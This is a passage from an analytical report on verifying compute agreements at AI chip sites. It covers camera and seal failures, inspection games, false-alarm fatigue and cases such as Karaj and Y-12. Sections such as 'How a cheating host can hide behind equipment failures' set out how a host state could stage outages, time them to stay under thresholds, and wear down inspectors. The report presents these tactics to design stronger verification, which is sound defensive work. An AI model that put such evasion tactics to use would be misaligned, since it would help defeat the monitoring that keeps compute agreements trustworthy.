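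|---|---|---|---|
| One outage among 40 cameras | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Camera and seal together, shared power | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| Camera and seal together, separate power | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Under any of the priors, the first row should not cause a diplomatic crisis and the last row justifies an immediate recount. Governments would disagree about the middle row, because a trusting one would see a 1% chance that the outage was deliberate and a suspicious one would see an even chance.

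The verifier could publish only the likelihood ratio and its reasons, and leave each government to apply its own prior. Work on nuclear treaties points towards such a division. *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence* (Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a Bayesian framework that starts from an assumed level of prior trust and combines data from several monitoring technologies. It separates the framework's statistical confidence from the US State Department's confidence judgements. However, any rule the verifier sets for when to send inspectors would still imply a view of how likely cheating is.

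Beaumont and colleagues accept that exact probabilities can be extremely hard to defend, so they let some vary within a range and use software to find the best and worst results. In one test that left open how the host would cheat, the chance of finding a tampered instrument never exceeded about 20%, though some of the model's inputs were arbitrary. The chance was highest if the host relied on tampering alone. They concluded that inspectors should also monitor the entrances for radioactive material, and they did not have to estimate how honest the host was to reach that conclusion.

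Failure rates can be measured, but they differ between sites. Suppose that half of 100 honest sites average 1.4 outages a year and the other half 4.2. The overall average is still 2.8, but six or seven sites would have seven or more outages each year, instead of the two or three expected if every site averaged 2.8. Nearly all of them would be in the worse half, so the same hosts would repeatedly come under suspicion because of damp buildings or old wiring. Each site needs its own expected rate, with a wide margin until the verifier has a few years of data.

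The estimate for a joint failure is just as sensitive. The 91% figure assumes that accidents disable two seals a year across 500 racks. If they disable 40 a year, which the published IAEA figures do not rule out, an honest site would lose a camera and one of its seals together about once in 520 months, and the probability of cheating would fall to 34%.

Common-cause failures are rare, so their frequency is even harder to estimate. For American nuclear power plants, analysts use a database of past failures maintained by the NRC and the Idaho National Laboratory. Even with these data, the NRC warns that uncertainties in its models could lead to overestimates. An overestimate at a chip site would help a cheat, because the verifier would too readily accept a joint failure of cameras and seals as an accident.

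The probability of the evidence given cheating is the least stable input, because a host that knows the model can stage an outage that the model rates as probably accidental, such as a power cut. Verifiers should therefore still do a recount that would take only an hour or two, even when the estimate is low. The estimates are more useful for choosing which racks to open first, where a mistake wastes a few hours of an inspector's time rather than leading to a false accusation against a state.

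## How a cheating host can hide behind equipment failures

A host that stages a power cut can pass it off as an accident more easily if real power cuts are common. A verifier can quantify this deniability, and one useful measure is the probability that an honest host would have had the same failure in the same period. At the example site with 40 cameras, an honest host would have at least one accidental outage in about 21% of months, so a host that deliberately disables a camera could plausibly blame an accident. The table gives the figures for other failure rates, starting as before from a one in 1,000 chance that the host is cheating.

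| Accidental outages a year | Honest months with an outage | Likelihood ratio of an outage | Chance of cheating after an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 2.3% | 43 | 4% |
| 2.8 | 21% | 4.8 | 0.5% |
| 28 | 90% | 1.1 | 0.1% |

At 28 accidents a year, an outage is almost no evidence of tampering. A host can also raise its site's accident rate, and so move it down this table, without touching a camera, by leaving a leaking roof unrepaired or running the cameras from an overloaded circuit. If neglect doubled the accidents to 5.6 a year, the likelihood ratio would fall from 4.8 to 2.7, and an investigator who examined any one of these failures would correctly conclude that it was an accident.

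### Staying under the threshold

The verifier can also track the total number of outages each year. An honest site that averages 2.8 outages a year has about a 2.5% chance of reaching seven. If the host stages an average of one extra outage a year at random moments, the expected number rises to 3.8 and the chance of reaching seven rises to about 9%. The site would therefore stay below a threshold of seven in most years. One staged outage a year may be all the host needs, since a single rack of 64 H100s could finish a banned training run in about six months.

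A host that counts its accidents can do better. Suppose it waits until late December and stages its outage only if the site has had five accidents or fewer that year. The staged outage can then never bring the total to seven, so the chance of being flagged stays at 2.5%, the same as an honest host's. It could do this in about 93% of years. The host would usually know its own total, because technicians have to come and repair the cameras. A rolling twelve-month count would make this tactic riskier, since later accidents would be added to the staged outage, but would not prevent it.

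Collecting records for longer does not help the verifier much. It would need about 35 years of records to tell a site with 2.8 accidental outages a year from one that also stages one a year, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the cheating. If accidents were ten times rarer and the host still staged one outage a year, it would need about seven years.

### An inspection game with false alarms

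These calculations treat the host's behaviour as fixed, but the host chooses how often to cheat based partly on what it expects the verifier to do. Game theorists took up this problem in the early 1960s. Talks on a nuclear test ban had stalled over whether to allow seven inspections a year, as the United States demanded, or three, as the Soviet Union offered (O'Neill 1991, *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*). *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which someone deliberately chooses which hypothesis is true. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004), the inspector aims first to deter a violation and, if that fails, to detect it as surely and as early as possible.

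A simplified game can model the chip site. Each month, the host decides whether to remove chips and use an outage to hide the removal. Outages happen in 21% of months when the host is honest and in every month when it cheats. The verifier sees only whether an outage happened, and after one it either accuses the host or does nothing. The payoffs below are invented.

| | Verifier accuses | Verifier lets it pass |
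|---|---|---|
| Host complied | host −2, verifier −1 | both 0 |
| Host cheated | host −4, verifier −1 | host +1, verifier −5 |

An accusation does the verifier 1 unit of harm, whether or not it is right, because it strains the agreement. Letting an outage pass does 5 units of harm if the host cheated and none otherwise. The verifier should therefore accuse when the probability of cheating is above 20%.

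Neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the verifier accused after every outage, a cheating host would always get −4, while an honest one would lose only 0.42 a month on average, so the host would never cheat. But then every outage would be an accident, and the verifier would do better never to accuse. If the verifier never accused, the host would cheat every month, and the verifier would do better to accuse again.

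In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, and this requires both to be unpredictable. Let q be the share of outages after which the verifier accuses. The host does equally well by cheating or not cheating when 1 − 5q = −0.42q, so q is about 22%. The verifier does equally well by accusing or not accusing when the probability of cheating after an outage is 20%, or odds of 0.25. Dividing these odds by the likelihood ratio of 4.8 gives odds of 0.052 before the outage, so the host cheats in about 5% of months.

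| Accidental outages a year | Host cheats in | Verifier accuses after | Honest host accused in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.6% of months | 20% of outages | 0.5% of months |
| 2.8 | 5% of months | 22% of outages | 4.5% of months |
| 28 | 18% of months | 31% of outages | 28% of months |

The percentages depend on the payoffs and are not forecasts, but the direction of the effects is more reliable. Frequent accidents lead to more cheating and more false accusations, so unreliable cameras hurt both honest hosts and verifiers. The verifier also accuses less readily as its equipment improves. In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, Wittman (1989) derives a related paradox, that governments will use a better verification technology less often.

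In every row of the table, the chance that the host cheated is 20% after an outage. Better equipment reduces cheating, but when an outage does occur, the verifier is no surer whether the host was cheating.

### Why better verification can leave more doubt

In the 1980s, American officials wanted arms control agreements that would leave as little ambiguity as possible about Soviet compliance. O'Neill argues that a better monitoring system can increase ambiguity, which he measures by how close the verifier is to a 50/50 belief that the other side cheated. A host that knows about the improvement is less likely to cheat, so when an alarm does sound, the verifier has more reason to blame its own equipment.

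O'Neill's game differs from the one above mainly in that the verifier does not know how much the host would gain by cheating. The gain is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The host loses 1 if it is caught. The verifier gets 1 if the host complies and is not accused, −1 if it misses a violation, and 0 whenever it makes an accusation. O'Neill solves the game for two tests.

| | Original test | Improved test |
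|---|---|---|
| Alarm if the host cheated | 30% | 76% |
| Alarm if the host complied | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the host cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Belief in cheating after an alarm | 63% | 50% |
| Belief in cheating after no alarm | 50% | 3% |
| Chance that an honest host is accused | 22% | 6% |
| Verifier's expected payoff | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The improved test is better in almost every respect, yet an alarm leaves the verifier with the greatest possible doubt. (The chance of accusing an honest host follows from the strategies O'Neill gives.)

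The 50% comes from his payoffs. In this example, a false accusation is exactly as bad for the verifier as a missed violation, so its threshold for accusing is 50%. A verifier that sometimes accuses after an alarm and sometimes doesn't must be at that threshold. Solving the same game with other payoffs shows how far the result holds.

| Verifier's view of the two errors | Belief after an alarm, original → improved | Host cheats, original → improved |
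|---|---|---|
| Missed violation three times worse | 36% → 25% | 28% → 4% |
| Equally bad (O'Neill's case) | 63% → 50% | 53% → 12% |
| False accusation three times worse | 75% → 75% | 67% → 28% |

The improved test cuts cheating sharply in all three cases and never makes the verifier surer of guilt after an alarm. But ambiguity in O'Neill's sense rises only in his own case. It falls in the first row, because 25% is further from an even chance than 36%, and stays the same in the last. O'Neill claims only that a better system can be more ambiguous, which still holds. This is not a general law, and doubt after an alarm is not a sign that the system is good.

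In another of his examples, a new test cuts false alarms from 20% to 10% and catches slightly more violations, yet the host cheats slightly more often, 14.3% of the time instead of 12.5%. The verifier can now be more cautious about making accusations, so it accuses far fewer honest hosts but also slightly fewer cheating ones, and the host anticipates this. Both sides still prefer the new test, but a chip verifier that buys more reliable cameras should not relax its response to the failures that remain.

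O'Neill's example also gives an honest host the same payoff whether or not the verifier accuses it. That is unrealistic for chips, because a wrongly accused host could lose its hardware. False accusations make honesty less attractive, which is another reason to keep accidents rare.

### Punishing accidents

An agreement lasts for years, so the main deterrent to cheating is the threat of losing the agreement's future benefits. States invite cheating if they never carry out this threat, but if they carry it out after every outage, an accident will end the agreement. A site with 2.8 accidental outages a year would have its first after about four months on average, and an agreement covering 100 such sites would have its first within about a day and a half.

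A middle course is to end the agreement after only some outages, again with probability q. Suppose the agreement is worth one unit a month to the host, and let α be the share of honest months with an outage. With an honest host, the agreement then lasts 1 ÷ (αq) months on average. Cheating raises the chance that it ends this month from αq to q, so the expected cost of cheating is

q(1 − α) × 1 ÷ (αq) = (1 − α) ÷ α.

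For a patient host, the deterrent is the same whether the states are harsh or lenient, because q cancels out. It depends only on the rate of accidental failures. With a 21% chance of an accident each month (α), the deterrent equals 3.8 months of the agreement's benefits. If the stolen chips are worth more than that to the host, no threat to end the agreement will stop it. The limit rises to 42 months at 0.28 accidents a year and falls to about three days at 28 a year.

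Fines have the same limit. A heavier fine deters more cheating, but an honest host also pays it after accidents. If the fine is large enough to deter cheating that would gain a host more than 3.8 months of benefits, an honest host would lose more in fines for accidents than the agreement is worth, and would do better to leave.

Real hosts are not perfectly patient, which makes cheating harder to deter. If the host values each month 1% less than the one before, and cheating is worth three months of benefits, the states have to end the agreement after at least 18% of outages to deter it. The agreement then lasts a little over two years on average, even though the host never cheats. If accidents were a tenth as common, ending the agreement after about 3% of outages would be enough, and it would last more than a century on average.

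In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a similar problem in a price cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output. When the price drops, the price alone doesn't show whether the cause is weak demand or a cheating member. The firms hold the cartel together by responding to any large enough drop with a price war of fixed length. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war punishes firms that they all know are innocent. The firms still have to fight these wars, because cheating would become profitable if they stopped.

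Governments would find it hard to punish a host they believed innocent, so they might prefer a more forgiving rule, such as acting only on outages in two consecutive months. An honest host would trigger that rule in about 4% of months instead of 21%. But a host that knew the rule could cheat every other month and would be caught only if an accidental outage fell in one of the months between.

All these limits rest on the assumption that the verifier learns nothing after the outage. The states can avoid them if they can find out what happened before they punish anyone. The best-documented recent case of a verifier trying and failing to do this occurred at an Iranian workshop in 2021.

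### The missing recorder at Karaj

The TESA Karaj complex, near Tehran, made rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA had four cameras there under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. After the United States left the deal, Iran cut back its cooperation, and in February 2021 it agreed to a temporary compromise. The cameras would keep recording, but Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over only if the parties revived the deal. After an extension, the compromise was due to expire on 24 June.

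On 23 June something damaged the workshop. Iran first said it had foiled an act of sabotage. Bloomberg (2021) reported that satellite images showed pieces of the roof missing. Iran blamed Israel, but nobody claimed responsibility. According to Israel National News, officials told The New York Times that the workshop was on a list of targets Israel had given the Trump administration.

Iran then took down all four cameras. The IAEA asked on 9 July to see them, got no reply, and asked again on 12 August. Inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September, 73 days after the incident. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two appeared intact. The inspectors recovered and sealed the storage media from three cameras, but the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were not among the remains.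 According to an IAEA report from November, there were no fragments of them either.

On 12 September, Iran agreed to let inspectors service the IAEA's equipment, and over the following days it did so everywhere except the Karaj workshop. On 26 September, the IAEA reported that inspectors had been unable to enter the workshop that day. Iran argued that the agreement had never covered Karaj. In October, it said its security and judicial authorities were investigating whether "terrorists" had used the agency's cameras to launch the attack, and it asked the IAEA to waive the cameras' legal immunity.

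The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, rejected the idea that the cameras had helped an attacker. The agency checks each camera on delivery and keeps it under continuous control after that. He refused to waive the cameras' immunity but offered to let Iranian officials examine them with inspectors present. According to Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021), he also pointed out that the installed cameras could not send data out. On 15 December the two sides agreed that Iranian officials could examine a sample camera and that the IAEA would install new cameras by the end of the month.

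Iran and the IAEA disagreed about what had happened to the missing storage unit. Asked on 17 December whether it could have vanished in the attack, Grossi replied, "We have doubts about that" (Khera, 2021, *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data*). Iran's atomic energy organisation insisted the next day that the sabotage had destroyed the records. The new cameras were in place by early January, but Masterson (2022), in *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, listed the missing unit as a key unanswered question.

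Some of the evidence favours Iran's account. An explosion in one part of the building might have wrecked one camera, badly damaged another and left two apparently intact, and satellite images show that the building was hit. The missing recorder fits less well. A blast strong enough to destroy it should have left pieces, unless somebody cleared them away, and Iran had sole control of the wreckage for ten weeks. The Jerusalem Post's *Mossad may have destroyed some IAEA equipment at Karaj* raises the possibility that Iran used the incident as cover for its own action against the equipment. Iranian investigators who suspected that the cameras were used for spying could also have kept the recorder to examine it, which would have been a serious breach even if Iran had diverted nothing.

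The recorder probably mattered less than the dispute suggests. IAEA equipment that does not send data to Vienna needs servicing every three months, so the missing medium probably held no more than about three months of pictures. The workshop then went without cameras for six months, during which Iran resumed production. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that the workshop had made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges since August. An explosion might account for the missing pictures, but the six-month gap lasted so long because Iran would not let the inspectors in.

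Nobody ever settled the matter. In June 2022, Iran had the agency's remaining cameras under the nuclear deal removed, and the IAEA wrote that it could not recover full continuity of knowledge of Iran's production of rotor tubes and bellows since February 2021. By late 2024, the IAEA (2024) was saying that continuity of knowledge about centrifuges and their parts could not be restored. Attacks destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop in June 2025. The agency repeated its finding in a September 2025 report, quoted by the Institute for Science and International Security (2025).

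### When a third party is the saboteur

Karaj and Chornobyl both raise the possibility that someone other than the host could deliberately cause a monitoring failure, which the two-sided games leave out. A rival state might attack a chip site to destroy the chips and wreck the cameras in the process. It might also damage only the cameras, to make the host look guilty or to bring down the agreement. The first case is easy to imagine under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, which allows states to sabotage dangerous facilities as a last resort. Such an attack could destroy the pictures that would have shown whether it was justified.

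Proof that someone tampered with equipment does not prove that the host did it. Suppose that, before an incident, saboteurs from a rival state were a fifth as likely as the host to disable a particular camera. If technicians then proved that somebody had cut its cable, there would still be a one in six chance that the host was innocent. That chance would be higher if a rival had already threatened the site, and lower if the camera was deep inside a guarded building.

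An attack also gives a dishonest host an unusually good opportunity to remove chips, because the host can cite smoke, rescue crews and a criminal investigation as reasons to make inspectors wait. A verifier cannot prevent that, but it can make sure the record survives. At Karaj, the only copy of the pictures was in the building. The cameras had no data link, which made Iran's spying theory implausible but also meant that one explosion could erase the evidence. If a camera sends each picture out within minutes, destroying the camera erases almost nothing. Hosts will object that such a link could guide an attacker, so the verifier may have to settle for an encrypted copy in a sealed store a safe distance away on the same site.

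### Reducing the host's cover

The verifier can reduce deniability most directly by making accidents rarer. A second camera on each door helps more than a slightly better one, because what matters is how often the verifier loses sight of a rack, not how often a camera breaks. The two cameras should have separate power supplies. In the earlier example, separate supplies made the joint failure of a camera and its seals 100 times rarer at an honest site. If a thief has to disable both the camera and the seals, separate supplies raise the limit on deterrence from about eight years of benefits to more than 800. Two unrelated failures are also harder for a host to stage than one power cut. O'Neill proves that, for any test that fits his model, making cheating harder makes it less likely.

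Even reliable equipment sometimes fails, which leaves a cheating host some cover. The other remedy is to recount the chips after every monitoring gap, as after a broken seal. The verifier in the game needed a 20% probability of cheating before it acted, because an accusation carries a large loss. If a recount carries a loss of 0.01 instead of 1, and the verifier still loses 1 when the recount finds a theft, the threshold falls to 0.25%. The probability of cheating after any outage at the example site is 0.5%, which is high enough to justify a recount.

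A trusting government that put the prior probability of cheating at one in 10,000 would still conclude that a recount was not worthwhile, so the agreement should make recounts automatic. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) analyse inspectors who announce their procedure in advance and find that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party's best reply is to comply. In the chip game, a host that knows a recount will follow every outage expects a payoff of −4 from cheating, so it has no reason to cheat.

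O'Neill objects that such announcements are hard to believe. Once the threat has deterred cheating, the verifier knows that the next outage is almost certainly innocent and would rather not respond. This is a strong objection to a promise to accuse or punish, but a much weaker one to a promise to recount, because a recount does an honest host little harm and the treaty can require it. With recounts, a cheating host can also no longer hide by staying under the threshold of seven outages a year.

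The workload would be modest. One hundred sites averaging 2.8 outages a year would have 280 gaps. With 12 or 13 racks in front of each camera, inspectors would open about 3,500 racks a year. At an hour or two per rack, that is full-time work for two to four people, not counting travel. They could reduce it by opening only racks whose seals were also in doubt.

A host can still refuse entry, as Iraq did in 1997 and Iran in 2021. But a refusal is harder to excuse than a camera failure, since a site rarely stays closed to inspectors for six months by accident. Honest reasons for delay, such as a fire or unexploded munitions, usually last days. The agreement could therefore set a fixed deadline for access that also applies after an attack, and treat a missed deadline as a violation regardless of why the camera failed.

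A recount cannot reveal chips that left and came back, so inspectors have to arrive before the host could make use of the missing chips. A host could stage a string of harmless outages, let the inspectors find every rack full each time, and wait for them to start responding more slowly.

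## Why real warnings get dismissed as false alarms

People tend to respond more slowly after repeated false alarms, even when nobody stages them, and a host could exploit this by staging harmless outages until inspectors slow down. Little is public about how this tendency affects nuclear inspectors. Pavao and Conti (2023), who studied the subject at Sandia National Laboratories, found no public documentation of how human error affects safeguards inspections. Most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments and from other jobs that involve watching for rare events.

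### How checks get shorter

The example chip site, with 500 sealed racks and a sensitive seal reader, has about 134 false alarms a year, or 11 a month. In January the resident inspector answers each alarm by cleaning the seal, reading it again, opening the rack and counting the 64 chips, and finds every rack full. By April the inspector has had more than 30 false alarms in a row and stops opening racks when the second reading looks normal. By autumn the inspector expects alarms from certain seals and writes "dirty fibre" in the log before leaving the office to check. If the inspector still visits the rack, it is only to look for dirt, which most seals have.

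The inspector is right that the next alarm is probably false. Real openings are very rare, and 30 harmless alarms suggest that the reader is too sensitive. But it is a mistake to check less thoroughly for that reason, because a recount takes so little effort that it is worth doing even when theft is very unlikely.

Shorter checks also miss the evidence that could show they are too short. If someone empties a rack in August and the inspector only cleans its seal, the alarm is logged as false. The record then seems to justify even shorter checks. A verifier can limit this by logging "alarm, rack opened and full" separately from "alarm, rack not opened" and counting only the first kind as false alarms.

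### Rare targets in visual search

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures in a mock baggage-screening task and say whether each contained a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this tendency to miss more targets when they are rare the low-prevalence effect.

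Some of the misses may be keypress errors. People who almost always answer "no target" speed up, and sometimes press the key before they have taken in what they saw. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. Two years later Wolfe's group responded with a study that used harder pictures, closer to real luggage. Volunteers still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct themselves.

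Later work has mostly confirmed the effect outside the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists, American airport screeners and drivers watching for road hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The 95% figure comes from covert tests of airport security, so the rarity of weapons probably doesn't fully explain it.

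Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of searches, and attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that people need stronger evidence before they react to a rare target, not that they stop looking too soon. If that is right, telling reviewers of camera footage to take more time will not help much.

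Reviewing safeguards footage is also a search for rare targets. A camera stream contains thousands of images, and according to *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries* (2015), only a very small fraction of them are expected to matter. At an honest chip site, none would show a theft. The laboratory figures are only a rough guide to how inspectors perform, because inspectors can pause the footage and could lose their careers by missing a target, while volunteers lose nothing.

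*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce the effect, but that how often a target appears influences people more than how much it is worth. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test images were no better than having two people screen each case.

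A chip verifier should therefore have two people review important footage separately. It should also plant events, mainly to measure its own performance. Headquarters could send someone to open 15 racks a year without telling the resident inspectors. Real openings would make up about 10% of the alarms at the example site, which is probably still too few to keep anyone alert. But if the inspectors counted the chips in only nine of the 15 racks, the verifier would know its alarms were getting too little attention.

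### Alarms that people hear and ignore

The "cry wolf" effect differs from the search experiments, where people overlook the target, because here people notice an alarm and decide not to act on it. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested this in 1995 with volunteers who had to respond to alarms while doing a demanding task. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so those whose alarms were usually false ignored most of them. Most of the other volunteers answered either every alarm or none.

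Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is a poor strategy when a missed alarm does great harm and responding takes little effort, because it is then best to answer every alarm. Matching would be disastrous at a chip site. A camera outage at the example site has about a 0.5% chance of being deliberate, so an inspector who matched that figure would investigate one outage in 200. Real inspectors would surely do better, since they have rules and supervisors, but they would still be inclined to investigate too few outages.

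Field studies give mixed results. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined nearly 500 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. About half were false, but the researchers found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more true ones. In the same year Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false.

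The difference is probably that air traffic controllers can see a conflict developing on radar, and many were already acting before the alert sounded. A family that hears a tornado warning at night often has only the warning and its memory of earlier ones to go on. An inspector whose camera has gone dark is closer to the family's position, unless a second camera or the seals can show what happened.

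### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons. The site budgeted about $150 million for security for fiscal year 2012. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the uranium. They painted slogans on it and hammered on its wall.

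According to the *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the site, the guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but nobody went promptly to look. One officer checked the area with a movable camera, although site rules did not allow this. The camera showed the intruders cutting a fence, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the window or gun port beside him.

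Officers also heard the hammering and assumed it came from maintenance workers. They told investigators that workers often turned up in the dark without notice. Managers said there was a process for approving such work, and the investigators could not reconcile the two accounts. The first officer to drive to the building did not see the activists until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

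A fixed camera that covered the place where they broke in had been out of service for about six months. The department required sites to begin repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but Y-12 did not classify its cameras as critical. When staff tested equipment, they checked only that it was sending a signal, not that all its features worked. Guards often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it. Managers received a daily list of faulty equipment but never assessed whether the faults together left part of the site unprotected.

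Instead of repairing a device quickly, the site could send an officer to look whenever an alarm sounded. One federal official told the investigators that such measures can become permanent. They also require an officer to make a trip for each false alarm, which is an obvious reason to start assuming that alarms are false.

A 2015 audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General, *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex*, gives figures on false alarms that the 2012 report lacks. After Y-12 connected a new, more sensitive alarm system to its old sensors, false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25%. (A nuisance alarm has a real but harmless cause, such as an animal.) Between May 2012 and July 2014, these alarms made up more than 35% of all alarms in an average month. Operators said the constant distraction made them less efficient.

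That share is smaller than the story of the break-in suggests. The remaining alarms cannot have been mostly intrusions, so they presumably came from authorised work and tests, which guards would also learn to treat as harmless. The average mostly covers the period after the break-in, when the site was already trying to reduce false alarms, so the share in July 2012 may have been higher.

At congressional hearings that September, lawmakers heard that the many false alarms from animals might have "numbed" the guards, Oak Ridge Today reported. A senior official told the investigators much the same. This is plausible, but nobody measured whether the guards responded more slowly as false alarms increased. The investigators also blamed poor communication, tight budgets and contracts that put one company in charge of the equipment and another in charge of the guards.

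The Department of Energy requires its sites to track how often their alarms are false. A later audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General found that another site, Hanford, tracked this for only one of its two alarm systems. A chip verifier that does not track its false alarms cannot tell whether its inspectors are at risk of the same habits.

### The Vela flash

On 22 September 1979 an American satellite, Vela 6911, detected a double flash of light somewhere in a huge area around the South Atlantic and Indian Oceans. An atmospheric nuclear explosion flashes briefly, dims while the shock wave hides the fireball, and then brightens again. The Vela satellites were built to detect this pattern and had recorded it for dozens of known tests. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel.

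The case against a nuclear test rests on a mismatch between the satellite's two light sensors. If both were watching the same distant explosion, the ratio between their readings should have stayed the same, but Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, explain that the readings diverged during the second pulse. A White House panel of scientists concluded in 1980 that a small meteoroid had more probably hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. The satellite was also ten years old, and American aircraft that searched for radioactive debris found none.

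Other experts disagreed at the time. According to the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents, a CIA-sponsored panel had decided only days earlier that the flash was likely a nuclear test. A senior intelligence official later called the White House study a "whitewash" influenced by "political considerations". Documents published by the National Security Archive (2006) show that many officials and government scientists also rejected the White House study's conclusion.

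Wright and De Geer re-examined the signal using newer research on dust in space and high-speed impacts. According to *The Vela Incident*, a later summary, they concluded that it was consistent with a nuclear explosion and criticised the panel for never presenting a model of how a meteoroid could have produced it. Recent studies lean towards a nuclear test, but the cause is still not settled. Cohen and Burr, who wrote up a 2019 conference of former officials, report that American agencies never agreed on a cause.

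The mismatch between the sensors was real, and a panel of independent scientists could honestly have given it great weight, so the official's accusation does not prove that politics decided the panel's answer. But a finding that a meteoroid had hit the satellite would have let President Carter do nothing, while a finding that Israel or South Africa had tested a bomb would have forced him, in an election year, to confront one of them or visibly abandon his policy against the spread of nuclear weapons.

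The panel also could not settle the question by visiting the site of the explosion, because nobody knew where it was. Inspectors at a chip site can open the rack, so a similar dispute should not last 40 years unless the host keeps them out or the chips have left the site and come back.

### The price of a finding

A verifier's staff face similar incentives in much smaller cases. If an inspector reports that somebody cut a cable on purpose, the host will deny it and may refuse the inspector's next visa, lawyers will examine every photograph, and governments will take sides. If the inspector reports that a trolley hit the cable, the case is closed the same afternoon and nobody asks for more evidence. An honest inspector who is unsure therefore has many reasons to report an accident.

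Similar pressure existed at Y-12, even though the site was guarding its own country's uranium. Before the new alarm system went live, its users listed almost 200 problems, 36 of them critical. The project manager put off dealing with them until after the launch, and security officials were asked not to raise them at the daily project meetings. The contractors assessed their own performance, federal officials based their quarterly reports on those assessments, and Y-12 had a reputation as one of the best sites in the nuclear weapons complex.

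Requiring evidence for every entry in the failure records reduces this bias, as long as "trolley" needs as much evidence as "cut cable". It also helps to have different people establish the facts and negotiate access with the host.

Inspectors who accuse a country of tampering over an ordinary fault can do as much damage as those who dismiss a real warning. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise, and Chinese officials and writers have cited the incident ever since as a reason to distrust American accusations. A chip agreement would depend on cooperation between the same two countries.

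Because cheating is unlikely, most of a verifier's suspicions would be wrong. If a verifier with 100 sites publicly questioned the host after every outage, it would issue a warning every day or two, and governments would soon dismiss these warnings as false alarms. Honest hosts would learn that reporting a broken camera brings an accusation, and would report faults later or not at all.

Routine recounts avoid most of this because they do not accuse anyone. The verifier can also report that it "could not reach a conclusion" for a given door and period without saying why, as the IAEA's no-fault category of anomaly allows. Hosts will object less to that wording if it appears in every report about every country.

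### Software that reviews the footage

*The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, by Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, reports that the IAEA's cameras run around the clock. They produce more footage than people can watch closely, so rare events can go unseen. For years the agency's software has flagged images in which something changes within an area the inspector marks in advance. This leaves fewer images to review, but the software also flags changes caused by shadows or passing workers.

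Newer software learns to recognise particular objects. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which a neural network located casks of spent nuclear fuel in 475 surveillance images. Its mean average precision, a score lowered by both missed casks and false detections, was 92.9%. In tests reported in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024), such networks found cask movements far more accurately than motion detection did. Inspectors still decide what each flagged event means.

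Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, is now introducing a tool that its inspectors train themselves. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool builds a separate model for each camera and area of interest, because objects and activities differ so much between plants. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool cut the number of events that needed manual review from 700 in six months to 11, while still detecting everything that matters.

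The reduction in workload is large and easy to verify. The claim about missed events comes from the tool's developer, which gives no miss rate. No one can measure how well such tools detect thefts either, because the footage used to test them presumably shows only declared work. Spotting a steel cask the size of a van is also a much easier task for a model than noticing a technician leaving with chips in a toolbox.

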